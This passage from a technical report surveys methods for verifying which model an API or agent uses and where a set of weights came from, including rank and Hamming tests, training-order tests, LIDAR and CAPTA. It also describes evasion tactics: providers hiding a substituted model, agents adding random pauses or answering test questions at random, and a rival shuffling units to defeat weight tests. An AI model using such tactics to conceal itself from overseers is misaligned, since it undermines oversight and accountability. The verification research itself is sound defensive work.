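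| Substitute | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Zhu and colleagues' rank test did no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. Gao and colleagues' test, however, was strong against 8-bit copies and weak only against 16-bit ones. The studies used different models, and Gao and colleagues had more data, with 250 answers of 50 tokens compared with Zhu and colleagues' 100 answers of 30. Gao and colleagues also compared tokens in that experiment, but most APIs return plain text, on which their test was weaker. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic result is probably more realistic for an ordinary customer.

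*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also found that detection depended on the question and the model. When it compared a very small Qwen model at 16 bits with its 4-bit copy, only some questions separated the two. In a control comparing two runs of the 16-bit version, no more than 3% of answers looked suspicious.

| Test | What the verifier needs | Requests per audit | Results for quantised copies |
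|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner, one-word answers | Samples from a trusted endpoint | 240 | No separate error rate |
| Gao and colleagues, Hamming test | Samples from a trusted copy | 250 | Good at 4 and 8 bits in their own tests, weak at 16 |
| Zhu and colleagues, rank test | The weights | 100 | Moderate at 4 bits, poor at 8 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | Probabilities from the endpoint | 10 | Not in their benchmark |

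Chauvin and colleagues expect their test to detect quantisation, because quantisation changes nearly every weight in a model. They are probably right, given how sensitive the test is to other small changes, but they did not include quantisation in their benchmark.

Mixing makes substitution harder to detect because, when a share ε of the answers comes from the substitute, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is only ε² times its value for full substitution. In the earlier example, an endpoint that always answered 47 had a squared discrepancy of 1.38 from the reference. If it did this for only a tenth of requests and used the reference model for the rest, the figure would be 0.0138. That is smaller than the 0.02 in the same example for a model whose answer shares differed only slightly from the reference.

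*API-TAIL* therefore looks for individual odd answers. It first measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. An honest provider's unusual temperature or system prompt tends to shift the whole batch of answers, so the method corrects for this shift using the single temperature that best recentres the batch. It then counts the answers that are still very improbable, and flags the endpoint if there are more than legitimate configurations produce. According to the paper, this detected low rates of substitution with few queries and beat versions of the rank and Hamming tests adapted to the same task. It should work best when the substitute is a clearly different model. A good 4-bit copy may give hardly any answers that look odd individually.

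### Timing, traffic and hardware

Network traffic can also help identify the model. Many services send text as they generate it, and although encryption hides the words, anyone on the network can see the size and timing of the packets. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) groups consecutive packets travelling in the same direction into bursts, then uses the number, size, duration and spacing of the bursts to identify which of ten cloud models is answering, and later adds ten more models. The paper treats this as a privacy risk because an eavesdropper could learn which model somebody uses, but a customer could collect the same measurements from their own connection.

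A customer using timing to check a model would need to keep the prompt fixed, as the benchmark does, because timing depends heavily on what the model is writing. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for either the first 50 numbers or 50 random numbers, and used only the delays to identify the request with 94.7% accuracy. Speculative decoding is one cause of such differences. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, so predictable text arrives faster. The paper also found that one packet can hold several tokens, so the gap between packets is not always the time taken to produce one token.

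Even with the prompt fixed, the 2026 benchmark could not separate a model's token generation time from the effects of the server and how the server splits text into packets. A provider that installs faster processors or changes its streaming software could therefore appear to have changed the model. Timing is probably most useful as a second test alongside a text-based one, since a new system prompt and a busy server are unlikely to cause false alarms at the same time.

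Hardware also affects token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues describe 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues that used rounding differences to infer which processor and software a model was running on. Results repeat exactly on the same platform but differ slightly between platforms. A verifier could use these differences to check whether a change in token probabilities came from new machines or new weights.

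A verifier with access to the provider's machines can check more directly by measuring memory use and speed. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a server using only 50 gigabytes can't be holding the 16-bit version. In an ordinary model, the processor reads every weight to produce each token, so when memory is the bottleneck, a 4-bit copy can run up to four times as fast as a 16-bit copy on the same chip.

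Such measurements are better at ruling out a claim than at confirming it. Any model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, whoever trained it, and a provider could load the advertised model into memory while answering customers with a smaller one. To rule this out, the verifier can rerun a sample of real requests with the claimed weights on the same machine and software. If the claim is true and the software adds numbers in a fixed order, the results should match the original outputs exactly. This check covers only the machines the verifier can inspect, and the provider may be sending some of its traffic elsewhere.

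## Checking where a set of weights came from

A developer may suspect that a rival's new model, advertised as trained from scratch, is a fine-tuned copy of the developer's own model. To find out, the developer has to separate three questions that sound alike.

Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, and a publisher can sign the hash so that others can check who released the file. A mismatch doesn't show whether the two sets of weights have a common origin.

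It is harder to tell whether one model descends from another, or whether their developers trained them independently, and both questions need statistical evidence. The questions differ because two models can be related without either descending from the other, as with two fine-tunes of Llama 2. A test that rules out independence therefore leaves several possible lineages, and the developer may need release dates or training records to choose between them.

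### With both sets of weights

Training starts from matrices of random numbers. Fine-tuning usually changes these numbers only slightly, so a derived model keeps much of its parent's random pattern. An independently trained model starts from different random numbers, so it should not share that pattern.

Comparing the files number by number can miss a shared origin, because many different files describe the same model. Each block of a language model has a layer of several thousand hidden units, each of which computes one number from the layer's input and passes it on. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's output. In many current designs, neither does doubling one set of weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it. Cosine similarity allows for the doubling because it depends only on direction. To allow for the swapping, a comparison can first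 match each unit in one model to the corresponding unit in the other. It can also compare the units' activations, the numbers they compute when both models read the same input.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a test on these ideas. Their null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are independent, which is true if each model started from its own random numbers. They treat only these starting numbers as random, so two models with different starting weights count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers.

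The test uses the order of the hidden units. Neither the random starting weights nor the usual training methods depend on a unit's position, so if two models are independent, unit 1 of the first is as likely to resemble unit 5,000 of the second as unit 1. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 still resembles unit 1 of the original unless somebody has rearranged the units.

For each layer, the verifier computes the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every unit in the first model and those of every unit in the second. An algorithm then pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If it pairs unit *i* with unit π(*i*) and the layer has *h* units, the statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

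$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

The correlation *r* is 1 if every unit's partner has the same number, and averages 0 if the pairing is random. Suppose a layer has five units, and the algorithm pairs units 1, 2 and 3 with the units of the same number, but pairs unit 4 with 5 and unit 5 with 4. The squared differences between paired numbers sum to 2, so *r* is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Under the null hypothesis, all 120 possible pairings are equally likely. Five of them have an *r* of 0.9 or more (the perfect pairing and the four that swap one pair of neighbours), so the p-value is 5/120, or about 4%.

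Real layers are too large for counting, so the test converts *r* into a p-value with the *t*-distribution. With 8,192 units, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a p-value below 10<sup>−19</sup>. Fisher's method then combines the p-values *p*<sub>ℓ</sub> from all *L* layers into

$$X=-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln p_\ell,$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom if the models are independent. A p-value of 0.1 is unremarkable for one layer, but if all 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 2 in 100 million.

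These p-values are valid whatever data the models were trained on. The developer of the first model also doesn't need to trust anyone's account of how the second was trained.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same Llama architecture. The p-values were negligible for all 69 pairs known to be related. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model derived from it by training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. Their p-value was still below 10<sup>−307</sup>, too small for the computer's number format. The p-value for Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, was 0.60. Using activations instead of weights led to the same conclusions.

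Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama is a programming model derived from Llama 2, but its text predictions were less similar to Llama 2's than those of the original Llama or Amber, a model from another organisation.

The test also linked Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model that leaked from the company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. The test can't show which model was derived from the other, but Meta had released Llama 2 before Miqu leaked, so Miqu was derived from Llama 2.

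Shared training data could cause false alarms, so Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data order. At four points in training, the test's p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, showing no sign of a link between the models. Training stopped at 18 billion tokens, far short of a full run, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on the length of training.

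A rival can defeat this test by fine-tuning a model and then shuffling its hidden units. The researchers therefore designed a second version that matches the units twice, using two different sets of activations, and measures whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling should change both in the same way. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 independent model pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and all the related pairs scored almost zero. The test still identified a Llama 2 derivative when the researchers replaced any one of its 32 hidden-unit layers with a layer trained from scratch to imitate the old one.

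The second version of the test can also compare parts of models. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks had probably supplied the smaller model's 28. In the first block, Meta appears to have kept 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units, taken from throughout the layer.

Other methods use quantities that stay the same when the weights are rearranged. HuRef, from 2024, builds them from products of weight matrices, but Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues found ways to rewrite a model that evade such comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Yoon and colleagues that reduces each layer's attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different words, to a few statistics. It then measures how closely the layer-by-layer sequences of these statistics correlate between two models. The method is simple,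 but two independent models with the same architecture and training recipe might well have similar sequences, so a verifier would need to compare the suspect with many unrelated models before relying on a high correlation.

### With query access only

A developer who can only query the suspect model has to look for inherited behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same short random prompts to the suspect and the alleged parent, and records how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the test repeats the comparison with control models that are not the suspect's ancestors. It counts the suspect as a descendant of the alleged parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with any control.

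For each control, a z-test asks whether the gap in agreement could be due to chance. With *T* prompts, agreement μ with the parent and μ<sub>*c*</sub> with the control,

$$z=\frac{\mu-\mu_c}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}},\qquad \bar\mu=\frac{\mu+\mu_c}{2}.$$

The Holm–Bonferroni method tightens the cut-offs to account for several tests. With two controls, the smaller p-value must be at most 0.025 and the larger at most 0.05.

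The choice of controls can decide the result. Suppose the suspect is a coding model that agrees with its alleged parent, also a coding model, on 40% of 1,000 prompts. The developer considers four possible controls, with these invented results:

| Control | Agreement with the suspect | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small general model | 25% | 7.2 | 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Larger general model | 32% | 3.7 | 0.0001 |
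| Unrelated coding model | 39% | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Another fine-tune of the alleged parent | 44% | −1.8 | 0.96 |

The result depends on which controls are used, even when the suspect and the parent stay the same. With only the two general models as controls, the test classifies the suspect as a descendant of the parent. Adding the unrelated coding model reverses that result, because most of the agreement between the suspect and the parent may come from both having learned to write code. Adding the last control would hide a true descent, because that model inherited the same habits from the parent.

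More prompts don't solve this problem. With 20,000 prompts and the same percentages, the gap between 40% and 39% gives a p-value of 0.02, so the test would again indicate descent if the developer used the first three controls. The gap is then probably real, but a slightly more similar training set could explain it.

Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. They tested over 600 models from Hugging Face in two collections, one with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and one with smaller models. The test had to pick a model's parent from all the candidates or find none. In the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall, the share of true descents that the test found, from 56% to 77%. Precision, the share of reported descents that were true, fell from 95% to 92%. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95% across the two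 collections and recall was 80 to 90%. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

Those results came from using every pre-trained model in each collection as a control. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and to below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. A developer can improve on random selection by choosing controls with the same purpose, languages and probable training data as the alleged parent.

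#### Using the order of the training data

The parent's developer may know the random order in which the parent saw its training data, which no independent model could reflect. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. They measure the probability the suspect assigns to each of the parent's training examples, then compute the Spearman correlation between those probabilities and the examples' positions in training.

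The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the parent's training run. If the developer shuffled the data, an independent model should not systematically give higher probabilities to examples that came later in that run, even if it was trained on exactly the same ones. The test therefore gives an exact p-value without control models. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the researchers also subtract an unrelated reference model's log probability for each example from the suspect's, which reduces the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

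The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1. To reach a p-value of 10<sup>−8</sup>, the developer needs about 3,100 examples if the correlation is 0.1 and about 315,000 if it is 0.01.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers published their training data in order. The test gave p-values of about 10<sup>−8</sup> or less for all but six. In the three weakest Pythia cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so evading the test this way would also make the model much worse. The method also exposed an apparent error in the documentation of one Pythia model. Its developers describe it as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test matched it to the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10<sup>−60</sup>).

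The main obstacle is that few companies publish their training data, let alone its order. A company can run the test privately, but outsiders would have to trust its report of the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that others can check. Access to the suspect model's token probabilities also helps, though the test still gave low p-values when the researchers estimated those probabilities from the tokens the model returned.

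The same idea can link a piece of text to a model without querying the model, but it requires either a lot of text or extra training. One version searches the text for phrases from the training data, and it needed more than a million tokens to give consistently low p-values. Another compares the original model with copies whose last stage of training used the data in a different order. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 640 tokens of text, the second version gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of trials gave 0.06 or more.

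#### Shared wrong answers

Work on image classifiers suggested a simpler way to compare models' behaviour, by looking at how they label ordinary photographs. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) made variants of 35 classifiers, for example by compressing or retraining them, and compared the labels from all 1,081 models. Most variants labelled the photographs more like their original did than like any other model did.

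A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so its answers are harder to compare than those of a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, avoid this problem by asking multiple-choice questions. Any capable model may give the correct answers, so they look for distinctive mistakes, much as a teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same unusual errors.

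The test starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. The source model answers each one with its options in four different orders. The test keeps a question only if the source chooses the same wrong answer in more than half of the orders, with enough confidence, and an unrelated model usually doesn't. It then uses the 40 questions that best combine the source's confidence with the rarity of the mistake. The suspect model answers all 40 in all four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the source's mistakes.

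In one example, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B made the same choice as the original on 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen3 1.7B, which counts as unrelated although the same company developed it, agreed with the original on 10, as expected from random guessing among four options. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller: the chat version agreed on 32 and Qwen3 1.7B on 21.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested 56 public models in seven groups with known ancestry, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised ones. Of the 770 pairs they compared, 98 were related. They also ran four earlier methods on the same pairs, including LLMmap and the next-token test. ZeroPrint measures how a model's answers change when the meaning of a prompt changes slightly, and LLMPrint measures a model's preferences between pairs of tokens.

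| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Related pairs found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10.2% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| Next-token agreement | 0.556 | 19.4% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7.1% |

This comparison exaggerates Stemma's advantage for a verifier who can control the prompt format. Half of the source models were base models, which received plain text, while most suspects received the same questions inside a chat template, the standard text that marks out a user's message. This difference in format seriously disrupted the earlier methods. When every model received plain text, next-token agreement had a larger area under the curve than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965). Stemma still found more of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, 89.8% against 81.6% for the best other method.

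Stemma's inventors ran the comparison themselves. A 1% false positive rate means about seven wrong matches among the 672 unrelated pairs, which all come from just seven groups, and most of the models have relatives in the test. But Stemma looks robust to ordinary changes in deployment. In a second experiment that varied system prompts, sampling settings and retrieved documents, it found 93.5% of related pairs at the same false positive rate.

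Another approach is to construct unusual prompts that make the source model give a particular response, then check whether the suspect model gives the same one. Zhang, Safronov and Martin place ProFLingo and the more recent RoFL in this group. Fine-tuning data seldom resembles such prompts, so ordinary fine-tuning probably does little to change the responses.

### Fingerprints inserted by the owner

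An owner can put a mark in a model before releasing it. One method fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. Later, the owner gives a suspect model the first part of the string and checks whether it supplies the rest. If the rest is eight random lowercase letters, an unrelated model has about a 1 in 209 billion chance of producing it by chance. A correct answer is strong evidence even without control models, provided that the string has stayed secret. Once the owner reveals the string to prove a claim, others can train their models to repeat it or forget it. The owner also needs a dated record to show that the claim is true.

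Inserting a mark requires changing the model, and doing so can't protect models that are already public. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that such marks have limited resistance to ordinary customisation. The best-documented weakness is in a different kind of mark, a statistical pattern that a model learns to leave in all its text. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues cite research by Gu and colleagues in which further fine-tuning removed this pattern.

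A secret string may last longer, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't specifically train the model to stop producing it, but a long training run could still overwrite it. Quantisation changes each weight only slightly, so it should do less damage to a string that the model has learned well. Merging is probably riskier, since averaging the marked model with an unmarked one could weaken the memory until the model no longer completes the string. These are only expectations, so before release the owner should fine-tune, merge and quantise its own marked copies and record how often the string survives.

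### Resemblance without descent

Developers often train on the same public text, so their models can be very similar without sharing any weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true derivative. In Nikolić and colleagues' collection of smaller models, the two most similar pre-trained models chose the same next token on 64% of random prompts. Choosing prompts on which the candidates disagree cut this agreement to 16% and reduced the number of prompts the test needed from 3,000 to about 500. Better prompts can't remove similarities that come from shared data, so a serious accusation should also rest on evidence from the weights or training order where these are available.

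Shared architecture is less of a problem for tests with a sound null hypothesis. All 21 models in the first weight experiment had the same architecture, and the test still separated the independent ones. But two models from one company may share an architecture, a training recipe and much of their data, so any behavioural test should include such pairs among its controls.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, makes it unclear what counts as "derived". A student that starts from fresh random weights is independent of the teacher under Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues' definition, however closely it imitates the teacher, but not under Kuditipudi and colleagues' definition, because the text it learned from depended on the teacher's training run. However, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested mainly fine-tuned models, and the faint trace left by the order of the training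 data might not survive distillation.

Many "distilled" models also start from somebody else's weights. The Stemma experiments include a version of Mistral 7B trained on outputs from a DeepSeek model. Zhang, Safronov and Martin count it as a relative of Mistral and not of DeepSeek. That label suits Mistral's owner, who wants to know where the weights went. If DeepSeek's terms had forbidden training on its outputs, DeepSeek would want to detect this model too, but a correct match with DeepSeek would be a false positive under these labels.

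An owner should say whether it is claiming that the suspect model contains its weights or that the suspect learned from its model's outputs. If the suspect repeats many of the original model's distinctive mistakes but the weight test finds no link, copied weights are unlikely unless somebody has disguised them well. The remaining explanations are distillation and shared training data. Behaviour alone may not distinguish these two, because a popular model's answers spread across the web and can enter a rival's training data without the rival ever querying the model.

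## Identifying the model and harness behind an agent

So far in this report, the verifier has been able to examine a model's answers or weights directly. But an agent's harness sits between the verifier and the model. The harness's instructions and tools change what the model reads, and the verifier may see only the resulting file edits, commands or web requests.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise models by their behaviour in one web-browsing harness, but the classifiers did little better than guessing in another. The two harnesses were Midscene, which gives a model only screenshots of each page, and Browser Use, which also gives it the page's text.

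Text-based fingerprints also lose accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tested LLMmap on 24 models inside three coding-agent harnesses, it identified the right model 45%, 57% and 56% of the time. Its reported accuracy was about 95% for 42 models in simpler applications. The two experiments used different models and training data, so the harness may account for only part of the drop. Gao and colleagues' Hamming test did better, at 67 to 81%, so the text still contains some evidence of the model's identity.

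The observer can make up for some of the loss by using the agent's actions as evidence. How well this works depends on whether the observer runs the agent, is visited by it or is attacked by it.

### When the verifier runs the agent

Wang and colleagues' method, LIDAR, is for a developer who controls a coding agent's tasks, files and tools but pays a remote service for the model. The developer gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions.

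| Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The prompt does not mention testing | The prompt tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
| Run the tests, fix a function that checks for even numbers, and confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Convert usernames to lower case, following this specification even if a test conflicts with it | The tests agree with the specification | One test requires capital letters to stay |

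Agents can fix the same fault in different ways. In one set of runs on the first task, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 searched for other uses of the function, examined the tests and ran them.

A sample consists of one run of each of the six versions, which LIDAR converts into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe behaviour in a particular version, such as whether the agent tested its work after the last edit. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations across the six runs of measures such as how often the agent used certain commands. LIDAR keeps the results for both versions of a task, not just their difference, because an agent that tests in both versions and one that tests in neither would both have a difference of zero.

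The three harnesses record events in different formats, so LIDAR first translates the events into shared categories such as reading, editing and testing. A shell command could belong to any of these, depending on its arguments. Wang and colleagues still enrol each model separately in each harness.

They use fifteen samples per model for enrolment, too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each model, so they pool the variation within all the models into one matrix and simplify it further. Each enrolled model then gets a mixture of fifteen bell-shaped distributions, one for each reference sample. The centre of each lies a quarter of the way from the model's average to that sample. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the Mahalanobis distance from a new sample to centre *i*, the model's score is

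$$s=\ln\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2t}\right)\right],$$

where *n* is the number of centres and *t*, set to 4, controls how quickly the score falls with distance. The model with the highest score is the best match.

Suppose model A has two centres at squared distances of 4 and 12 from the new sample, and model B has two centres that are both at 8. The average squared distance is the same, but the mixture scores A higher (−0.88 against −1.00) because the sample is close to one of the ways A usually behaves. In practice, the mixture was only slightly more accurate across two harnesses than a standard method with one centre per model (95.1% against 94.6%), so most of LIDAR's accuracy seems to come from the tasks and features.

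LIDAR identified the right model out of 24 in 91.4% of samples in the OpenCode harness, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent. The mini-swe-agent result is the most convincing, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the features and settings using only the other two harnesses. Leaving out any of the three tasks reduced accuracy, and leaving out the one with the conflicting test reduced it most, by about 7 percentage points.

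The results were weaker when some models were not enrolled. With 16 models enrolled, LIDAR accepted and correctly named 71 to 76% of samples from known models, depending on the harness, and wrongly accepted 12 to 15% of samples from unknown ones. LLMmap accepted at least 90% of the unknown samples, though its detector, unlike LIDAR's, had no examples of unknown models to learn from. The final test included only four unknown models, so one unusual model could change the result considerably. A developer using these thresholds would fail to confirm about a quarter of true claims. Wang and colleagues judged each sample separately, so repeating the tasks and combining the evidence might help.

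They also tested two ways a provider might hide a model, using six GLM and Qwen models. In the first, the provider added a system instruction to suppress or change the model's statements about its identity. LIDAR's accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% in mini-swe-agent. In the second, the provider removed model names from the final reply, tidied its spacing and added a notice that it would not disclose the model. This did not affect LIDAR, but it reduced the Hamming test's accuracy in OpenCode from 83% to 17%, no better than guessing among the six models.

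The second result is unsurprising, because the provider left the agent's actions and intermediate messages unchanged. The model would be harder to identify if the provider instructed it to test its work exactly as another model does. Wang and colleagues did not test this case, or an agent that uses different models for different steps.

*AgentProv*, the test based on equivalent tools, needs less from the agent. For instance, a verifier could offer a model three weather tools that do the same job and count how often it picks each one. The method tests a single claim about a model, so it does not need references for every possible substitute, but a failed test does not show which model the provider is using.

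Pasquini and colleagues describe another active method, *AgentTrace*, by Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026). The verifier tells an agent to copy ambiguous strings into a tool call, which causes errors, and identifies the model from how the agent repairs them. Like LIDAR, this requires the verifier to be able to give the agent instructions.

### When the agent visits a website or service

A website can record what a visitor does, even though it can't choose the visitor's task. Lugoloobi and colleagues added a small JavaScript program to web pages that logged the time of every click, scroll, key press and page change. They gave 14 models the same 600 questions to answer on Wikipedia and 450 shopping tasks on Amazon, all through Midscene. From each visit, they computed 41 features, including the delay before the first action, the variation in the gaps between actions, and how far down the page the agent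 scrolled.

The study's best classifier, which combines many decision trees, had an average F1 score across models (macro F1) of 79% and 75% on the two sets of Wikipedia questions and 74% and 73% on the two sets of shopping tasks. Random guessing would give about 7%. The headline figure of 96% is the F1 score for a single model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The lowest score for any model was 45%.

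These scores come from training and testing on the same kind of task. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested it on the other, macro F1 fell to 41% in one direction and 50% in the other. The score for identifying Qwen3.5-27B fell from over 90% within each set to below 2% when the training and test sets differed. A site owner therefore needs training data from a wide range of tasks, even for a single website.

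Timing was the most informative kind of feature. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran nine of the models on their own processors and used the other five through commercial APIs, so a classifier that relies on pauses may partly have learned to recognise the server. They could still identify three of the open models well after changing the software that ran them, but they did not vary the processors or the location of the servers.

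They also tested whether an agent could hide by adding random pauses between its actions. The pauses sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on normal visits, but retraining on delayed visits restored most of it. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it used. In a separate experiment on shopping tasks, prescribing a fixed browsing procedure reduced macro F1 from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96. Both defences therefore lose most of their effect once the site owner collects examples of them and retrains the classifier.

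Training on both harnesses together similarly gave macro F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.81, so a site owner may not need to know which harness an agent uses if the training data includes it. Short visits are harder to classify. Macro F1 averaged over the four sets of tasks was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

For the open-set test, Lugoloobi and colleagues left out each model in turn and measured how well the classifier's confidence separated it from the other 13. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.60 for most models, only modestly better than guessing. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, among the easiest to identify when enrolled, scored as low as 0.38, so the classifier was usually more confident about its visits than about visits from the enrolled models.

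Other studies identify the whole product. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), cited by Lugoloobi and colleagues, distinguishes seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, by their behaviour on the page and their browser attributes. Each product has its own harness, so a correct match could come from the harness and reveal little about the model.

Someone who can only watch the network faces a similar limit. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), which Lugoloobi and colleagues also describe, uses packet data from agents' tool use to identify the application and infer things about the user. The application's tools help shape the traffic, so identifying the application does not necessarily identify its model.

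#### Asking the visitor questions

A service can get stronger evidence by asking the agent questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) replaces the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, with multiple-choice questions about preferences. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Flash always chose red.

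The answer options matter as much as the question for telling models apart. Yan and colleagues asked four models to choose a shape for the player tokens in a board game, and all four always chose "meeple", a small wooden figure. When the researchers removed that option, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always chose a knight, Claude Sonnet 5 a thimble, Gemini 3.7 Flash a cone and Kimi K2.6 a car.

To find such questions automatically, Yan and colleagues started with 275 candidates and had seven models suggest answers to each. They kept the 30 questions with the least overlap between the models' suggestions. Another model then removed options step by step, keeping a change if it improved at least two of three measures of how well the answers separated the models. This raised the average accuracy of identifying the seven models with a single question from 47% to 67%.

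The service enrols a model by asking it each question about 50 times. If the model picks option *o* in *c* of *T* trials and there are *J* options, its estimated probability is

$$\hat P(o)=\frac{c+1}{T+J}.$$

Suppose a question has eight options, and in 50 trials model A always chose red while model B never did. Adding 1 to each option's count gives estimates for red of 51/58 for A and 1/58 for B, so an answer of "red" favours A by 51 to 1. It also keeps every probability above zero, so one unexpected answer can't rule out the right model. As in Parikh's audit, the service then chooses the model that gives the answers the highest total log probability.

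When Yan and colleagues queried 25 models directly, this method identified the right one in 99.0% of trials using ten questions. They then tested seven of the models inside four agents (OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness), which answered the questions while fetching a weather forecast. Average accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with thirty, which would take three visits.

Some of the results behind the ten-answer average were poor. Claude Sonnet 5 was correctly identified only 67% of the time in OpenClaw, possibly because OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices. The agent test was also easier than the main one because it had only seven candidates, the same seven models that Yan and colleagues had used to develop the questions. They resampled the answers 1,000 times but collected only five answers per question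 for each combination of agent and model, so the results are less precise than they look.

The user's task can also affect a model's answers. When asked to choose a museum exhibit, MiniMax M3 most often chose a dinosaur in a neutral setting, but chose something related to space nine times out of ten while looking up flights. Combining ten questions limited the effect on accuracy, which was still about 99% for both weather and flight tasks with references from the neutral setting.

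Yan and colleagues tested CAPTA on unknown models by enrolling between 5 and 20 of the 25 models and treating the rest as unknown. With 30 questions and a threshold meant to reject 5% of known models, CAPTA rejected 98% of answers from unknown models when 5 models were enrolled and 90% when 20 were. The rate would probably fall further with a hundred models enrolled. With 20 enrolled, CAPTA correctly accepted and named about 95% of known models. These tests queried models directly, so they do not show how often CAPTA would reject an unknown model inside an agent.

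Agents could refuse such questions or answer them at random once developers know about the method. Yan and colleagues suggest mixing them with real CAPTCHA puzzles so that the agent has to take part. This would discourage refusal, but an agent could still solve the puzzles and answer the preference questions at random.

### When the agent attacks a decoy

A defender under attack usually cannot give the agent a CAPTCHA or influence its task. In one 2026 campaign, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek as the model and Hermes Agent as the harness, but only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Pasquini and colleagues cite this case to explain why defenders need evidence that does not depend on such mistakes.

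Shibboleth is a system of honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract attackers. Each honeypot offers something valuable, such as passwords, but an agent has to provide identifying evidence to get it. The system is named after the biblical password whose pronunciation revealed a speaker's origin.

#### Declared names and writing style

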